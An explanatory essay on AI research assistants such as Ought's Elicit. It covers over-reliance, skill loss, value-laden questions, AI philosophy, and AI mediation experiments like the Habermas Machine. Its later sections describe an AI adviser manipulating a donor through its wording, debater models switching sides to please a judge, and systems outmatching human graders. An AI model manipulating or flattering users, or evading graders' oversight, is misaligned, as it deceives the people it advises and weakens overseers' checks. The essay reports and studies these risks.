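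Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of ideas but the laboratory can still test only eight, it leaves twelve untested each month instead of two. The scientists may save hours on every idea without reaching more conclusions. They would still benefit if they used the saved time to choose better ideas or test them more carefully, but the survey did not measure the quality of scientists' conclusions. It also relied on scientists' own estimates of the hours saved and had no comparison group.

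Ought relied on similar evidence for Elicit in 2022, when users said it saved them one or two hours a week. A questioner suggested a randomised trial to test whether the tool helped researchers, and Ought replied that it would probably run one at some point.

### Over-reliance, lost skill and similar ideas

AI help can make people less accurate when the AI is wrong. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looked for visual defects in games. When the AI missed a defect, testers who used it were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for testers who worked without it. Testers who had both the AI and detailed background information were right 35.7% of the time, so knowing more about the task seems to have kept the AI's mistake from misleading them. The background information did not help when the AI reported a defect that wasn't there.

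How much people trust a tool also depends on what it shows them. *Human–AI Complementarity* found that people relied too much on a model when it showed them its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence instead. This supports Ought's preference for tools that let people see the evidence, though participants in that experiment were checking claims rather than making open-ended decisions.

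Ming tried a stronger remedy, a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. About 30% of its users reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of people with ordinary models. Those inclined to copy an answer could no longer do so and scored 14.9, about the same as people without a model. Users rated it only 1 or 2 out of 10, so a company that chose its product by customer satisfaction would probably drop it.

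People may also learn less when a model does the difficult part. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers worked with an unfamiliar programming library. Those randomly assigned an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without one scored 67%. The assistant did not make them significantly faster on average. Some participants used it in ways that kept them thinking, such as asking for explanations, and learned about as much as those without it. The study measured learning over a short period, so it does not show that experienced people lose skills they already have.

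Another concern is that people who consult the same model may come to think alike. The average of many forecasts is usually better than most individual forecasts, because people's errors partly cancel out. If nine people make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is a third as large. If a shared assistant gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of their average is about three quarters as large as an individual's. Even if the assistant also cut each person's error by a quarter, their average would be less accurate than without it.

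Evidence is mixed on whether machine help harms a group's combined judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the group's combined judgment worse. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar effect in creative writing, where ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. Schoenegger and colleagues, however, found no consistent sign that their assistants made the crowd's forecasts less accurate. Models can also make similar predictions to one another. Mantic found little benefit in combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro for this reason, while its own trained model added more because its predictions were different.

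In 2022, a reader asked Ought whether Elicit would strengthen confirmation bias by making it easier to find support for an existing belief. Ought hoped to help people who collect one-sided evidence by accident, by making good reasoning at least as easy as finding that evidence. It expected that Elicit would give people who do this deliberately little that other AI search tools would not soon offer. In Ming's pilot, the people who used a model to check a guess seem to have collected one-sided evidence by accident, and ordinary chat models did not prevent this.

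### Better reasoning for any purpose

Even a tool that reliably improved reasoning could help people do harm. One questioner told Ought that "high quality reasoning" is about as general an ability as anyone could build, and could be used to plan military robots as easily as to avoid disasters. Ought replied that every tool has other uses but usually works best for its intended purpose, and that it could monitor how people used Elicit and restrict harmful uses. Ought considered misuse easier to deal with than alignment because society already faces similar problems.

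Monitoring can work for a service that one company runs, but it does not control what others do with the same methods. A reader of an earlier announcement had warned that Elicit would be fairly easy to copy. A general ability can also quickly attract buyers with different aims. For example, some start-ups sell forecasts to hedge funds and governments, according to the Hindustan Times.

Ought also faced the objection that better research tools would speed up AI development. It argued that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up AI research noticeably, it should also be very useful for AI safety research. Ought planned to favour safety researchers, especially those working on conceptual questions, though it admitted that it was not yet serving them well. It expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall, partly because the tool might encourage developers to build systems whose reasoning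 people can check.

This reply holds only if safety research would gain at least as much as other AI research, which is doubtful. Researchers trying to raise a model's benchmark score can quickly check whether an idea worked, whereas experienced safety researchers often disagree about which projects are worth doing. Current models are much better at work that can be checked quickly. A tool that helped both groups equally could still shift the balance towards safety if its makers gave safety researchers earlier access or more support, but this becomes harder once competing companies sell similar tools to everyone. Ought could favour some users over commercial success partly because it was a non-profit, and Elicit has since become a company.

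## What if the answer depends on values?

One of Ought's examples of an open-ended question is "Which causes should I support?" The answer depends partly on facts. Suppose a donor is choosing between a charity that hands out malaria nets and one that campaigns to free hens from cages. Researchers can estimate how many lives the nets save, how many hens a campaign frees, and whether other donors would have paid for the work anyway. But the donor can't learn from these estimates how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's life.

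Suppose a donation could either save one child or keep 10,000 hens out of cages for a year (these figures are invented). Helping the hens is better only if keeping one hen out of a cage for a year is worth more than a ten-thousandth as much as saving a child. If better evidence cuts the number of hens to 5,000, the threshold rises to a five-thousandth. Evidence can change the threshold, but the donor has to decide whether helping a hen is worth more or less than that.

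Sometimes a rough decision is enough. A donor who is sure the figure is below a millionth can ignore the hens and use evidence to choose between malaria charities, which all pursue the same aim. But better data about campaigns gives little help to a donor who can only place the figure between zero and a thousandth. Research on how hens feel pain might narrow that range, though two people could accept the same research and still disagree about how much the pain matters.

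### Endorsement after deliberation

In 2018 Ought proposed training a model to work on questions that depend on values by taking the steps "that people would endorse after deliberation". The model would learn from records of people's workspaces.

This standard follows people's judgment after reflection, which can differ from what they like at first. A donor might give to one charity after seeing a sad photograph, then, after a week of reading, wish they had chosen another. Developers also don't have to settle ethics in advance, because the system could remain as uncertain about hard philosophical questions as people are.

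Ought admitted that the standard contains a "weird loop". The system is supposed to improve deliberation, but deliberation also determines what counts as an improvement. Ought thought this could be useful, since the standard might rise as people's thinking improved and stay ahead of the system, much as the discriminator stays ahead of the generator when programs learn to make faces. But the discriminator has real photographs to compare with. If people's deliberation went wrong, the standard would too, and the system's scores would still look good.

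Philosophers have long used a similar standard, which the American political philosopher John Rawls made famous as "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes people going back and forth between their judgments about particular cases and their general principles, revising either until the two fit together. For example, a donor might believe that money should go wherever it saves the most lives, but also feel certain they were right to help a neighbour whose house burned down. The donor can give up that judgment or amend the principle to allow for personal ties. Two people can follow this procedure carefully and end up with different principles.

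Others have tried to define an AI's goal in this way. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In 2012 Christiano proposed defining the goal as whatever a person would eventually write down after thinking in ideal conditions with practically unlimited time and computing power. His later proposal, HCH, applies similar reasoning to single questions. A person can roughly carry out Rawls's procedure, but a machine would have to predict the results of Yudkowsky's and Christiano's because nobody could carry them out.

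### Where reflection might lead

Ought left open whether a large system built on human deliberation would reach very different conclusions depending on how it started, or whether all careful starting points would lead to the same conclusions. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by Wei Dai, expected the conclusions to differ. The reader argued that even a plan as simple as "learn a lot of facts first" leaves open which facts to learn first, and each fact affects how a person understands the next. For example, a donor who first learns about factory farms may come to see every charity differently from one who first learns about malaria wards.

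The reader compared reflection to factorising an enormous number, where someone can use the best method they know for a century and still get the wrong factors. Another reader replied that a number has the same factors however anyone looks for them, whereas a person's values may be nothing more than what an endorsed process of reflection produces. Even if that is right, two processes that a person would endorse could lead to different answers. In that case, "what they would endorse after deliberation" doesn't pick out one answer, and whoever builds the system has to choose the process. A donor might be content with any of several answers, but the choice matters much more if a system will take irreversible actions based on the answer.

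Persuasion can also be mistaken for reflection. Carlsmith imagines an AI that knows a person's answer to a question will depend on how the AI words it. Asking the person which wording is fair doesn't solve the problem, because the AI has to word that question too. Suppose a donor talks to such an adviser for ten hours and comes away convinced that only hens matter. The donor has deliberated and endorses the conclusion, so by Ought's standard the adviser has succeeded. One could ask whether the donor would still approve after learning how the adviser chose its words, or whether an adviser arguing the other side could have convinced them just as easily. These checks would catch some manipulation, but a skilled enough persuader could also win approval for its methods.

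### Can anyone say what makes philosophy good?

These problems would be easier to solve if people could reliably tell good philosophical reasoning from bad. Dai doubts that they can. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes how he moved from decision theory to asking what philosophers are doing when they do philosophy, made little progress, and found almost nobody else working on the question. Mathematicians can check a proof and forecasters can wait for an outcome, but philosophers have no comparable test for an argument, so it is unclear what developers should train a machine to do.

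Carlsmith suggests training models on excellent examples of human philosophy, having the best philosophers grade the results, and then using methods such as debate to go beyond what those philosophers could judge alone. In a comment, Dai objected that such feedback is slow and expensive, and that human graders will not hold up against a system that is far better than they are at finding the graders' weaknesses. Philosophers also disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. Training on one tradition would impose it on everyone else, and training on all of them would reproduce their mistakes. Dai fears that AI will overtake people at most other things before philosophy, and that by then it may be too late to stop.

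Carlsmith agrees that ethics has nothing like short-term forecasts to practise on. But he argues that recognising the most dangerous behaviour, such as an AI lying about its motives or killing people, doesn't require subtle philosophy. Developers could first build systems that avoid such behaviour, then use those systems to help with harder questions. He makes an exception for manipulation, because advanced systems will be in a position to manipulate the people working on the problem.

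In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, giving about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. This is partly because people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers could grade a model on the quality of its reasoning, even if they disagreed with its conclusions. The improved model could then grade the next one, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this might never settle anything if an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian reason equally well. Graders may also disagree about the quality of the reasoning. When experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research, they agreed little more often than chance until they had discussed the proposals.

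The researcher Carl Shulman offers a second plan, in which developers would train several advanced AIs to reason by different rules, such as giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would test the AIs on questions with known answers, then ask the most accurate ones the moral questions. Unlike the other proposals, this one includes a test that a bad method of reasoning could clearly fail. But a preference for simple theories might help in physics and still mislead someone about what to value. An AI could also reason perfectly from a mistaken intuition about hens, and no test in physics would reveal the mistake.

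One of Dai's readers doubted that there is any right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. The reader thought long chains of abstract reasoning lead people astray unless they keep testing themselves against reality, for instance by building a company. Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify. Another reader pointed out that if no method is correct, people have all the more reason to decide which one they want before they delegate philosophy to machines. If developers never decide, their models will still reason in some way, but not one the developers chose deliberately.

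Dai's own proposal is to postpone very powerful AI while humanity slowly corrects its flaws. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has argued for a long period of reflection before any irreversible choices, saw this idea and Dai's as parts of the same thing. But he wasn't sure how to give a clear meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy.

### Debates about moral questions

Even when a question has no right answer, researchers can study what sways a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, and some were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question to four models five times, then reworded it. They kept only the 145 questions on which rewording changed no model's answer, and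 treated each model's usual answer as its own view.

The models then debated one another in three turns of about 200 words each, and argued both sides of every question. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that a debater defending its own view may often have been defending the judge's view too. When the debaters argued simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time, whoever was arguing for it, so it seems to have relied heavily on its own opinion. Models that learned from similar text probably share many opinions. When a different model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and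 more relevant.

Before some of the debates, the researchers described to the debater a judge whose values clashed with its own, then let it choose a side. The debaters often switched to the side such a judge would favour, but rarely switched without the description. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings. No people judged these debates, so they may not show how a human audience would react. But they suggest that an adviser could mislead our donor by arguing best for opinions it picked up in training, or by choosing its side to please the donor.

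### Statements a group can accept

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a model as a mediator between people who disagreed. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Groups of about five people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had four steps:

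1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system treated these predictions as votes and put forward the winners.
3. The group ranked those statements and wrote criticisms of the favourite.
4. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group voted again.

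In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member also wrote statements, with training and the promise of a bonus. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human's 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human writers were amateurs, so a professional mediator might have done better.

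Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side. A group split four to one scores 60, and a group split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average, as they would if one group in five moved from a three–two split to a four–one split. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together. However, groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the mediation procedure may matter more than whether a machine carries it out.

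Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority's view more often than towards the minority's. The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no expert testimony and the system did not check facts, so they could have converged on a mistake.

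Critics have questioned the Habermas Machine's aim as well as the evidence. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the system's design builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The way it combines preferences is an example. Suppose five people rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all rate another 6. Adding up the ratings favours the first statement, 37 to 30. A rule that looks only at the least satisfied person, which *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* calls Rawlsian, favours the second. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because people can exaggerate ratings, but using rankings is also a choice about fairness.

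Participants may not have noticed such choices. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a letter in which Cohen and Kugelberg suggest that people may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective. Others may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it. In reply to the objection about consensus, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

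### An answer for each person, or one for everyone

The donor doesn't need anyone else's agreement. An adviser could explain the facts, help the donor work out how much they care about hens, and recommend a charity that fits. Another donor with the same facts but different values could get a different recommendation. Many causes would receive money, including some that a common statement might leave out because few people care about them.

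A personal adviser may reinforce the opinion its user started with, as the debaters did when they changed sides to suit the judge. Objections from other people are harder to avoid, and one reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* attributed much of society's moral progress to people with different blind spots pointing out one another's errors. An adviser could present the best objections from people with other values, but only if the donor wanted to hear them and asked.

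Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. In the early 2000s, Americans began to reconsider how hospitals should allocate donated kidneys, which required a single rule for weighing urgency against the years of life a transplant would add. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* recounts that public consultation led to a ten-factor formula that doctors and patients widely praised, but the process took 20 years. An AI mediator that drafts statements in seconds could be valuable even if it only shortened that process. A patient considering laser eye surgery can decide alone how much halos matter, but a public health service has to adopt one policy on whether to pay for the surgery.

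Another limit for large groups is that people still have to read and respond to one another's views. *Habermolt* (2026) explores giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. The representative could start from that person's values and still negotiate a common answer. But it would have to guess how the person would have changed their mind after hearing everyone else, and the person would not have done the deliberating that was supposed to justify their endorsement.
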